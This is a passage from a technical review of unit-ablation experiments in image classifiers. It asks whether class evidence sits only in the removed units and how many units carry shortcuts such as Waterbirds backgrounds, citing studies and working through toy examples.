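where $\tilde p_c$ is the rescaled share for class $c$. Entropy is low if a neuron is active for few classes. With ten music genres, a neuron that is equally active for all of them scores 2.30, and one that is active for only two, equally often, scores 0.69. After leaving out neurons that were rarely active, Kawamura and colleagues kept those with the lowest 1% of scores and assigned to each class the ones that were active for it most often. This gave an average of 70 neurons per genre and 172 per emotion.

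One study removed only the neurons that two classes shared, not all the neurons of either class. Switching off the neurons shared by anger and happiness damaged those two emotions, as the labels would suggest. For the neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the reported effect was a gain for country and pop, two genres to which the neurons were not specific.

The intact model classified classical music and jazz perfectly, so these classes may have had enough margin to withstand the removal of the neurons. Both tests suggest that class-specific neurons affect classification, but only the emotion test supports the stronger claim that a neuron's label predicts which classes fail when that neuron is removed.

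### Checking the label itself

A label can also fail to predict damage because it is wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels were correct. They first picked neurons with a clear preference, meaning that their strongest responses were far above their median response. For each neuron, they grouped the picture regions that activated it most and used CLIP to suggest concepts for each group. They then generated pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model and counted how often these pushed the neuron above the level it exceeds for only 1% of ordinary pictures.

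For one neuron in an 18-layer ResNet, the new method proposed the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, and those of the beards 26%. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, pictures of the concepts that network dissection named activated their neurons 45% of the time on average. The new method reached 86%, or 73% when it didn't discard labels that failed this check.

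Ji and colleagues then removed a neuron with a clear label, neuron 39 in the 50-layer ResNet, which responds mainly to the eyes of cats. Removing it lowered accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. They describe a similar pattern in a vision transformer. The label predicted the damage well here, but they present this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often accurate labels give accurate predictions.

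### Choosing units by their influence

Strong activation doesn't always mean a unit matters to a class. A unit in a ResNet's last layer has little direct effect on a class, however active it is, if the weight linking them is close to zero. If the weight is negative, the unit lowers the class's score. Prince and colleagues suspect that activation predicted damage in their AlexNet partly because of the rectifiers, which pass only positive values to the next layer.

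In the late layers of some transformers, a unit's concept label seems to stop predicting which classes fail. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares features that sparse autoencoders learned from a vision transformer's activations with features they learned from estimates of how much each component contributes to the output. In late layers, the features most active for a class diverged from those responsible for the classification, and some worked against it. Removing features chosen by contribution had a more class-specific effect there than removing features chosen by activation.

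*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active for it. Classes also differed in how many neurons they relied on. Almost three times as many neurons had their most selective effect on one class's accuracy as on another's.

Removing a few features chosen for their influence on a class can greatly reduce accuracy. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), researchers used the weights between learned features to find the ten most strongly linked to each ImageNet class, then replaced their activations with the mean. Average accuracy in a CLIP model fell from 60% to 22%, while removing random features had little effect. Choosing features that tended to be active together was less effective than choosing them by weight.

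A concept label can pick out units that aren't responsible for a model's errors, as a study of radar images shows. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a transformer that reconstructs missing parts of a radar image. They looked for neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy noise that hides detail in radar images. They found 38, of which 36 still passed the test when most of the image was hidden. They then gave the model a noisy image but set these 36 neurons to the values they would have had for the clean image. This should have repaired some of the harm done by speckle if these neurons were responsible for it, but reconstruction became slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%.

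Singh and Krishna also chose 64 neurons in the first layer by estimating how much a change in each would affect reconstruction quality. Restoring these recovered 44.1% of the lost quality on new images. Almost all of this gain (96.5%) remained when they kept the speckle neurons at their noisy values. In deeper layers, neurons chosen by estimated effect recovered 18.8%, while the same number chosen by their response to speckle recovered −3.1%.

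This experiment repairs units instead of removing them, and it measures reconstruction, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. But Singh and Krishna also ran an ordinary ablation, replacing the activations of the 64 neurons with their averages on clean images. This lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042, compared with at most 0.002 for six control sets, so the model needs these neurons even when there is no speckle.

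## Is the evidence for a class held only in the removed units?

When a class collapses after an ablation, the network as trained can't recognise it without the removed units, but other units may still contain evidence for it. They may respond to the same things but have too little influence on the class's score. Different training might also have spread the evidence over the whole layer. Experiments with joint removals, other training methods and retraining after damage all suggest that networks often have such spare evidence, but nobody appears to have looked for it directly in a class that collapsed after unit ablation.

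### What a removal proves

A set of units is necessary for a class if the network fails on the class when the set is removed. It is sufficient if the network still recognises the class when all the other units in the layer are removed. A set can be both necessary and sufficient without holding all the evidence for the class. It holds all the evidence only if the other units contain no information that a later layer could be trained to use to distinguish the class.

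Suppose two small networks each recognise 80 of 100 pictures of ski resorts. Both label a picture "ski resort" if that class's score is above 1, which is the fixed score of the strongest rival class. In the first network, the score is the activation of unit A, which is 3 for the 80 pictures with plenty of snow and 0 for the other 20. Unit B responds to beaches and doesn't affect the score. In the second network, A and B both respond to snow with an activation of 3, and the score is their sum, so each snowy picture scores 6.

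| Units removed | Network 1: evidence in A | Network 2: copies in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 correct | 80 correct |
| A | 0 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| all except A | 80 | 80 |

In the first network, removing A breaks the class, so A is necessary. In the second network, A supplies half of the score, but removing it alone doesn't break the class. Only removing both units shows that the network needs at least one of them. Keeping only A gives the same result in both networks, so a test of sufficiency can't show whether the same evidence also exists elsewhere.

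The first network could also have a unit C that responds to snow exactly as A does but has zero weight in the ski resort score. Every number in the first column would stay the same, and removing A would still ruin the class, even though C contains the same evidence. Ablation can't detect C, because removing a unit that doesn't affect the score changes nothing. To find it, an experimenter would have to train a new final step that can use C.

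Copies also explain why a greedy search gives only an upper bound on the smallest set of units whose loss ruins a class. Suppose that the second network has five more units, D1 to D5, and that each is needed for a different five of the 80 recognised pictures. The smallest destructive set is still A and B. But a greedy search starts by comparing single removals, and removing A or B alone loses no correct pictures, while removing any D unit loses five. The search therefore removes all five D units first, leaving 55 correct pictures. It then removes A and B, so the class fails after seven removals instead of two.

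### Removing pairs and whole groups

Copies like A and B seem to occur even in very small networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to 94.6% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They then removed units from the first hidden layer, first one at a time and then in pairs. The most damaging single removal lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, while four of the 20 units hardly mattered.

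Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes after losing both units but classified them correctly after losing either one. Meyes and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, in which one unit can make up for the loss of the other.

The two units may be copies, but each could also make up for the loss of the other while responding to a different cue. Suppose that in the second toy network A responds to snow and B to ski lifts, and all 80 pictures show both. The table would be the same. Pictures with only one of the cues, such as a ski resort in summer with lifts but no snow, would distinguish the two cases. The network with two snow units would get such a picture wrong, while the network with a snow unit and a lift unit would get it right.

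Removing larger groups of neurons shows how redundant a layer is. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons from each layer of a CIFAR-10 network in order of how informative they were about the class. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing these 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the most informative neurons were removed. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so many of the other 150 must have been able to replace them.

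By this standard, the ski resort units of Bau and colleagues look more like the third layer, since removing 20 ruined the class and keeping only those 20 nearly preserved it. With their current weights, the later layers of VGG-16 can't get much evidence for ski resorts from the other 492 units. Neither test would detect units like C, whose evidence those later layers don't use.

The effect of removing a unit also doesn't show how much evidence the unit contains. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two units that are each either on or off, where the class is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so it provides no information by itself, but the two together determine the class. Removing either one therefore destroys the classification. In contrast, a unit that contains all the evidence can be removed without any loss if it has an exact copy.

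### Zero or the average

Some of the damage from an ablation may come from the value that replaces the activation, rather than from the loss of the unit's information. A unit in the next layer adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an experimenter replaces the activation $a_k$ of unit $k$ with a constant $r$, the sum in the next layer changes by

$$\Delta z = w_k\,(r - a_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight between the two units. With zero, the change is $-w_k a_k$, so nothing happens on pictures where the unit was silent anyway. With the mean activation, the changes average out to zero over all pictures, but almost every single picture gets a change.

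If a unit for beds has an activation of 10 in the 5% of pictures with beds and 0 in the rest, its mean activation is 0.5. Setting the unit to zero lowers its activation by 10 in the pictures with beds and changes nothing in the other 95%. Setting it to its mean lowers its activation by 9.5 in the pictures with beds and adds a false signal of 0.5 to all the others. One such signal is harmless, but replacing 100 units of this kind with their means adds up to 100 false signals to each picture.

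For a unit that is always active, setting the activation to zero disturbs the later layers more than replacing it with the mean. If the activation varies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5, replacing it with the mean changes it by at most 1. Setting it to zero removes about 5 on every image and gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training. The resulting errors may then be due more to this unfamiliar input than to the loss of what the unit detected.

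Rectified units with narrow preferences, like the bed unit, output zero on most pictures. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. In the fully connected networks of Amjad and colleagues, zero did slightly more damage than the mean in a few cases, so neither constant is milder in general.

For the class that fails, the choice between zero and the mean may matter less than these comparisons suggest. On a picture of a bedroom, setting the bed unit to zero lowers its activation by 10, and setting it to the mean lowers it by 9.5. The two constants differ mainly in their effect on all the other pictures. Classes collapsed with zero in the VGG-16 of Bau and colleagues and with the mean in the Inception-v3 of Ghorbani and Zou, but the two studies used different networks and rankings. Running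 the same ablation with both constants would show how much of a class's collapse comes from unusual inputs to the later layers.

### Units compared with random directions

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. This makes it less likely that a layer's evidence for a class is spread over many units so that no single unit is special.

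Some arithmetic shows why this is evidence about where the class information sits. Removing the direction $r$ (a list of 256 numbers whose squares add up to 1) turns the activations $x$ into

$$x' = x - (r\cdot x)\,r .$$

Suppose that a picture activates only unit A. Removing a direction from the layer multiplies A's activation by $1 - r_A^2$, where $r_A$ is A's entry in the normalized direction vector. For a random direction in a layer of 256 units, $r_A^2$ averages 1/256, so A keeps about 99.6% of its activation, and the other 255 units receive small errors. Removing unit A itself eliminates its activation. If the evidence for a class were spread evenly over arbitrary mixtures of units, removing a unit would do about as much damage as removing a random direction.

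The result therefore supports Zhou and colleagues' idea that classes rely on particular units. But almost any direction chosen for a reason should do more damage than a random one. A stronger test would compare the best single unit with a mixture of units chosen because it separates one class from the others, which the rotation test doesn't include. If removing the mixture did more damage, most of the evidence for the class would lie in the combination. Leavitt and Morcos asked for this comparison in their proposal for a more demanding test.

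### Training that spreads the evidence

How much a class depends on single units also varies with the training method. In the AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues, batch normalization made single classes less dependent on single units but left overall accuracy about the same. Two networks that recognise scenes equally well can therefore differ in how much removing single units harms their classes.

Morcos and colleagues found a likely reason in their CIFAR-10 networks. Batch normalization made units less selective but increased the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class. The typical unit therefore carried more information overall, but about several classes instead of a lot about one.

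The unmodified AlexNet used dropout only in its two large fully connected layers. Adding it to conv5 also protected single classes from ablation, but fewer units in that layer then matched a named concept. The evidence for a class and the named concepts both seem to have spread across more units, so a network that is more robust to ablation may also be harder to describe unit by unit.

It is less clear whether dropout removes a network's dependence on a few units. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, and that training does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires. They trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on the correct labels and some on shuffled ones. All of them kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout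 rate. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

In terms of the toy example, dropout may turn the first kind of network into the second, which still works after losing A but not after losing both A and B. Zhou and colleagues compared their networks by removing single units, which can't distinguish a class whose evidence has a few copies from one whose evidence is spread thinly over the layer. Repeating the greedy search on the network with dropout would show whether a class there fails after 12 removals or after 100.

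### Training against selectivity

The penalty on class selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos added to training shows how much of it a network needs. They repeated each setting from 20 random starting points. These are the results for the 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, where a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it:

| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
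|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3.0 | 0.12 | about the same as with no penalty |
| beyond −3.5 | below 0.10 | increasingly worse |
| +5.0 | higher | about 25% |

The 2-point gain at $\alpha = -1.0$ is more than ten times the reported uncertainty of either figure. The network could also lose two thirds of its selectivity without becoming less accurate. A network similar to VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 0.5% in accuracy when the penalty cut its selectivity to a fifth, and about 1% when it cut it to a tenth.

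So training doesn't have to concentrate the evidence for a class in units that respond mainly to that class. The experiment measured only the overall accuracy of intact networks, so it doesn't show whether the penalised networks are also harder to damage. A unit with low class selectivity can still be vital to some classes.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked for selectivity hidden in mixtures of units by searching each layer for the mixture with the highest possible class selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, unlike in the other layers, this maximum stayed nearly the same as the penalty grew, probably because these layers are so close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes. Penalised networks may therefore still have directions in these layers that matter to a single class, but the directions would no longer line up with units. Researchers have run most of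 the collapse experiments in these same late layers.

It is odd that networks develop selectivity at all if they do well with so little of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed 50-layer ResNets through 90 epochs (passes through all the training pictures) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four groups of layers. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

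They also removed units during training, starting with the most selective ones, and compared the effect with removing units in random order. In the first three groups, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later on, although the trend was unclear in the second group. Random removals in these groups were equally harmful throughout training and always did more damage than removing selective units. In the last group, by contrast, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

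Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three groups at different times. A strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) from the start made the network clearly worse for the rest of its training, but the same penalty did hardly any harm when it began in the second epoch. A weak penalty ($\alpha = -1$) made little difference whenever it began, which fits the earlier results of Leavitt and Morcos. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from the first phase of training, when the network needed them, though it is still unknown why it needs them then.

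### Retraining a damaged network

If a network quickly relearns what it lost, the remaining units must be able to support the task. Meyes and colleagues tested this in VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. They removed 25% of the filters in one of the two convolutional layers that mattered most to overall accuracy. They then retrained the network with the layers before the damage fixed, so it could adapt only from the damaged layer onward.

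One epoch of retraining brought top-5 accuracy back to within 1 point of its original value. The researchers then repeatedly removed a random quarter of the layer's filters, retraining after each round, until about 80% of the filters were gone. Accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. After retraining, a fifth of the filters in an important layer could therefore do most of what the whole layer had done.

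But an epoch on ImageNet means training on more than a million labelled images, so the recovery mixes evidence already in the remaining filters with what the network learned afterwards. The figures are averages over 1,000 classes, so they would hardly change if a few classes never recovered. Meyes and colleagues also didn't choose the filters to break a particular class.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found damage that retraining could not repair. Their paper, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, uses "neuron" for a single weight, or one connection between units, so a filter contains many of their neurons. They sorted all the weights of a trained network by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups. For each group in turn, they set the weights to zero and kept them there while retraining the rest for 20 epochs. They tested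 a small early network (LeNet-5) and 18- and 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

The network recovered after the removal of any group of weights except the largest 10%, sometimes to more than its original accuracy. The abstract gives the lasting loss from removing that group as 10–20%, but the paper describes a much worse result for the two ResNets on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance. When Chen and colleagues divided the top group more finely, they traced the permanent damage in the ResNets to a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%. The network recovered almost fully from the loss of the other large weights.

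Chen and colleagues warn that removing the largest weights takes away a substantial part of the network's capacity, which could explain some of the failure. But the number of weights removed can't explain it alone, because the network recovered after losing any other tenth. More likely, losing those few weights leaves the network in a state from which it can't recover in 20 epochs of training. The paper reports no measure of variation between runs, so such an extreme effect from a narrow band of weights needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

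The study bears only indirectly on whether the evidence for a class is held only in the removed units. It reports accuracy averaged over all classes, and it deletes scattered connections rather than silencing units. It does show that retraining can fail even when most of the network is intact, so if a class didn't recover after retraining, that wouldn't prove the evidence for it was gone.

### A new readout on the remaining units

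The most direct test would be to train a new linear readout, or probe, on all the remaining units while leaving the damaged network unchanged. If the probe could recognise ski resorts from the 492 units that Bau and colleagues left in place, those units must contain evidence that the original network didn't use. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a class whose accuracy collapsed after unit ablation.

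*Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes new linear readouts, each trained on only 50 neurons of an undamaged network. Readouts using the 50 neurons most closely aligned with a class recognised that class better than readouts using 50 random neurons, and those using the 50 least aligned did worse. The evidence available to a new readout is therefore unevenly distributed too. But a readout limited to 50 poorly aligned neurons is at a much greater disadvantage than one that can use all neurons except 20 well-aligned ones.

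The closest experiments on failed classes come from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget part of its training data without training a new one from scratch. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made networks forget whole classes, then trained a new linear readout on their last layer of features. In one of the methods they tested, the network trains further on pictures of the unwanted class with random wrong labels. As a control, they trained new networks that had never been given the class. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes:

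| | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, new readout | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| After random labels, network's own output | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| After random labels, new readout | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| Never trained on the class, new readout | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |

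The networks appeared to have forgotten the classes completely, but a new readout recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues trace this to the network's final weights. The features of a forgotten class stay distinct from those of other classes, but the final weights no longer align with them, so the class doesn't get a high score. Changing only those weights was enough to make a class disappear from the output. A network can therefore have zero accuracy on a class while the evidence for that class is nearly intact one layer earlier.

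A control network that had never trained on the CIFAR-10 class still supported a readout with 77.4% accuracy on it, and for the single CIFAR-100 class the control did better than the original network. Features learned for the other classes are apparently good enough to recognise an unfamiliar one. The control falls behind when many classes are left out of its training. In the last column, it reaches 30.4%, while the network trained on random labels reaches 57.8%.

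*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a weaker control. It also describes CIFAR-10 networks that keep a forgotten class readable despite low output accuracy, but the class was no longer linearly separable after retraining without it. Both studies used CIFAR-10, so the control's strength probably depends on details such as which class is missing and how the researchers train the readout. In this second study, one unlearning method came close to the retrained network. In the first study, the same method left a readout with 74.8% accuracy, slightly below the control.

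Choosing which weights to change doesn't seem to help erase a class. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the random-label method in an 18-layer ResNet. One changed only the weights that most affected the loss for the unwanted class, another changed an equal number of random weights, and the third changed all of them. The forgotten class was equally recoverable from the features in all three. The weights selected for different classes also overlapped heavily, so the selection was barely specific to the class. Forcing the changes into the earlier layers also removed the class from the output, but the class remained linearly separable.

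Unlearning adjusts weights and can leave all the features in place, whereas ablation removes some of a layer's activations. A new readout after ablation would therefore probably recover less than these experiments did. How much less depends on what the other units detect. A network needs units for snow, mountains and trees to recognise other scenes besides ski resorts, and some of these units would remain after the top 20 are removed.

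The control that Gao and colleagues used, a network trained without the class, would matter just as much here. Suppose a new readout on the 492 remaining units recognised 50 of the 100 ski resorts. If a readout on a network trained without ski resorts did equally well, the surviving evidence would be general information about scenes that any such network has. If it did clearly worse, training on ski resorts would have left evidence for them outside the 20 units. A new readout after removing 20 random units would show how much accuracy the readout loses simply because it has fewer units.

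## How many units carry a shortcut?

Nobody seems to have counted the units that carry a shortcut the way they have been counted for ski resorts, where removing 20 units was enough to break the class. The published numbers for shortcuts are often smaller, between one and three, but most of them don't count the units that respond to the misleading cue. Some count units that help the network correctly label exceptions to the cue, and the smallest comes from an edit that can cancel a cue without locating the units that respond to it.

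### Three things to count

Waterbirds is the usual dataset for testing shortcuts. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from the Places dataset, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart can do well by using the background. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water form the minority groups, and worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

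In such a network, "shortcut units" could mean three things. They could be the units that detect the cue, such as units that respond to water. They could be the units through which the cue changes the class score, which excludes water detectors that don't affect the answer. Or they could be the units that store exceptions, which help the network label particular training pictures where the cue is misleading.

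Suppose a network labels an image "waterbird" whenever a score is above zero. A waterbird adds 1 to the score and a landbird subtracts 1. One unit adds 1.5 if the background is water, and another subtracts 1.5 if it is land. The network classifies birds correctly on their usual background and incorrectly elsewhere. For example, a landbird on water scores 0.5. Zeroing the water unit lowers this to −1, which is correct, and waterbirds on water still score 1.

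The network could also have a unit that responds to only one training picture, a waterbird on land, and raises that picture's score from −0.5 to 0.5. Zeroing this unit would make the network mislabel that picture and change nothing else. So removing a unit through which the cue acts should help minority pictures, while removing a unit that stores exceptions should hurt minority pictures in the training set and not affect new pictures.

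### Units that detect the cue

Several units often detect the same thing. In the VGG-16 network that Bau and colleagues studied, the last convolutional layer had more than one unit that matched "airplane" and more than one that matched "head".

Bau and colleagues' experiments on image generators give an idea of how many units can share a concept. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, in this case an outdoor scene with a church. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well each matched trees, then removed the top 20. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, so the units were fairly specific to trees, but almost half of the tree area remained.

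In a second generator, which makes pictures of kitchens, unit 314 matched windows. Its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units could apparently produce them too.

These numbers don't carry over directly to shortcuts in classifiers, because they come from a generator, which draws objects instead of recognising them. The experiment also ranked units by their overlap with trees instead of the damage from removing each one, so a different set of 20 might have erased more. Still, it shows that a list of the units that best match a concept can miss much of the network's representation of it.

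It is also hard to decide which units to include, because many respond to the cue and to the class itself. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, looked for misleading units in the final features of a classifier (the values from which it computes the class scores). For each class $y$ and each feature $i$, they computed

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on mislabelled pictures of } y \;-\; \text{median activation on correctly labelled ones}.$$

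They flagged a feature as biased if this difference was above zero, since a feature that is more active when the network fails on a class probably isn't evidence for that class. In their simplified model of the data, this happens when a feature still contributes to the answer in pictures where the cue points to the wrong class. Zheng and colleagues warn that flagged features don't represent only the cue, and unflagged features don't represent only the class. The number of flagged features is therefore not the number of units that detect the cue.

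A classifier may keep using a cue even when only a weak trace of it remains. Zheng and colleagues worked with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. When they set the flagged features to zero and retrained the final layer, worst-group accuracy was 87.3%. When they multiplied the features by 0.2 instead, it was only 71.5%, about the same as with no suppression (73.0%). This is probably because the retrained layer can make up for the weaker features by giving them weights five times as large.

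A count made in one layer may also miss most of the units involved. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean data and on data with a shortcut, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. Layers throughout the network contributed, across several architectures and three image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Shallow layers mainly encoded the shortcut, while deeper layers mainly lost features that would have identified the class on clean data.

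In simple cases, the units for a cue can be separate from those for the class. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses an artificial task in which the cue is a simpler function of the input than the true signal. In experiments on one of its settings, the trained network split into two groups of units, one for the cue and one for the signal, and the cue units remained after the network had learned the signal. One could count the shortcut units exactly in such a network, but the mixed features in *NeuronTune* suggest that cues and classes rarely have separate units in image classifiers.

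### Units that store exceptions

The method for finding units that store exceptions comes from research on wrong labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the pictures random labels, which a network can only memorise. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean pictures, they removed the network's most important channels one by one until its prediction changed. They had to remove an average of 5.1 channels for the mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for the clean ones. The important channels were mostly in similar layers for both groups.

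You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this idea to shortcuts. They started from a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds, which has four groups:

| Group | Training pictures | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% |
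| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% |

You and colleagues chose channels in two ways. One ranking used the size of a channel's weights. The other used the gradient of a group's loss with respect to the channel's weights. They zeroed the top one, two or three channels and recorded the change in each group's training accuracy,

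$$\Delta_g = \left|\,A_g - A'_g\,\right| ,$$

where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ before the removal and $A'_g$ the accuracy afterwards. The largest change was 11.96 points in the minority groups, after the removal of two channels, and 2.15 points in the majority groups, after the removal of three. With five channels chosen by weight size, the change for landbirds on water reached 20.72 points.

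You et al. conclude that a small set of units holds spurious features. But their formula takes absolute values, so these figures don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. They give signed values for a nearly identical experiment, in which they replaced the weights of the chosen channels with tiny random numbers. Accuracy on both minority groups fell in every setting, by up to 11.80 points, while majority accuracy fell in some settings and rose in others.

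This is the opposite of what should happen when a network loses a shortcut. Without the units that carry the misleading background cue, the network should label more landbirds on water correctly. The channels that You and colleagues identified help the network with minority pictures, so they can't mainly be carrying that cue. They are better candidates for units that store exceptions.

The changes in test accuracy also fit storage of exceptions, at least in one group. You and colleagues compared training and test accuracy for the channels with the largest weights. These are the absolute changes in points:

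| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, training accuracy changed much more than test accuracy, as it would if the channels had helped the network memorize particular pictures. But the group has only 56 training pictures, so the three changes in training accuracy amount to two, four and six pictures. For landbirds on water, the pattern is much weaker, and after three removals test accuracy had changed more than training accuracy.

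Another possible explanation is that a group near 50% accuracy is easier to disturb than a group near 100%, because more of its pictures have small margins. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a few channels lowers every margin by 0.3. Given the four training accuracies from You and colleagues, landbirds on water would lose 11.7 points, waterbirds on land 11.2, and the two majority groups 2.5 and 2.3. These losses are close to the largest changes You and colleagues measured, even though the calculation assumes the channels have no special role in any group.

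The contrast also looks different when the changes are counted in pictures. The 11.96-point change is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The 2.15-point change is about 75 pictures if it occurred in landbirds on land, or about 23 if it occurred in waterbirds on water. Either way, the answer changed for at least as many majority pictures as minority pictures.

But the test results count against this explanation. The minority groups have test accuracies of 35.68% and 56.98%, so their test pictures should be about as easy to disturb as the training pictures, yet accuracy changed by at most 2.48 points. Fragility alone can't easily explain why removing three channels changed the answers for 6 of 56 waterbirds on land in the training set but hardly affected those in the test set. However, the test comparison covers only channels chosen by weight size, and the largest change from removing up to three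 channels came from channels chosen by gradient.

Removing random channels from the same layers would help separate the two explanations, but the controls You and colleagues describe all alter the selected channels, either by adding random noise to their weights or by replacing the weights with random values. These controls show that the result doesn't depend on zeroing, but they don't show what removing other channels would do. Another problem is that You and colleagues ranked channels by gradient separately for each group, using that group's own loss, so they may have removed different channels when testing minority and majority groups.

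Zeroing channels in CelebA classifiers gave similar results. The largest change in the minority group's training accuracy was 10.24 points, after removing a single channel, and the other three groups changed by at most 5.29 points. In Waterbirds, the channels that mattered most within each layer were spread over several early layers.

### Fewer channels to flip a minority picture

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, took up the method of Maini and colleagues more directly. They trained a 50-layer ResNet to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only about 1% of the training pictures show blond men. For 100 pictures from this group and 100 from the others, they searched for the channels whose removal would flip the network's answer. At each step, the search removed the channel with the largest effect on

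$$L(x_i) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} L(x),$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the loss on the chosen picture and $B$ is a random batch of other pictures. The second term steers the search away from channels that the network needs for pictures in general.

Pictures of blond men needed considerably fewer removals. Nanfack and Belilovsky take this as a sign that the network had memorised them, like the mislabelled pictures in the earlier study. But a picture with a small margin also needs fewer removals, whether or not the network has memorised it. The number of channels that must be removed to change the network's answer therefore reflects both how fragile the answer is and how the network stores it.

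They also measured worst-group accuracy after removing the channels found for each picture. On the training set, removing the channels for blond men did less harm than removing those for other pictures. On the test set, it improved worst-group accuracy in about 75% of cases.

The improvement is surprising if these channels only store exceptions, because removing them should then break the picture they were chosen for and have no effect on new pictures. Some of the channels may also push new pictures of blond men towards the wrong answer, in which case they partly carry the shortcut. Many other disturbances might have helped too. The network labelled only about 45% of test pictures in the worst group correctly, so anything that made it answer "blond" more often would raise this figure. Nanfack and Belilovsky don't report the effect of dropping random channels, so it is unclear how much better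 75% is than the result of random removal.

Their training method, also called FairDropout, does not require searching for these channels. It splits a chosen layer's channels into two sets. All training pictures use the shared set, and each picture also uses its own fixed selection from the other set, which is meant to absorb what the network memorises. At test time, the network uses only the shared channels. On CelebA, with a fifth of the layer shared, worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the memorising channels on and about 80% with them off.

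In this case, the experimenter decides how many units may store exceptions. In one series of CelebA runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.14% to 71.66% when the shared part of the layer fell from a half to a fifth. But these networks were trained to keep exceptions in set places, so the results don't show how many units store exceptions after ordinary training.

### Misleading features per class

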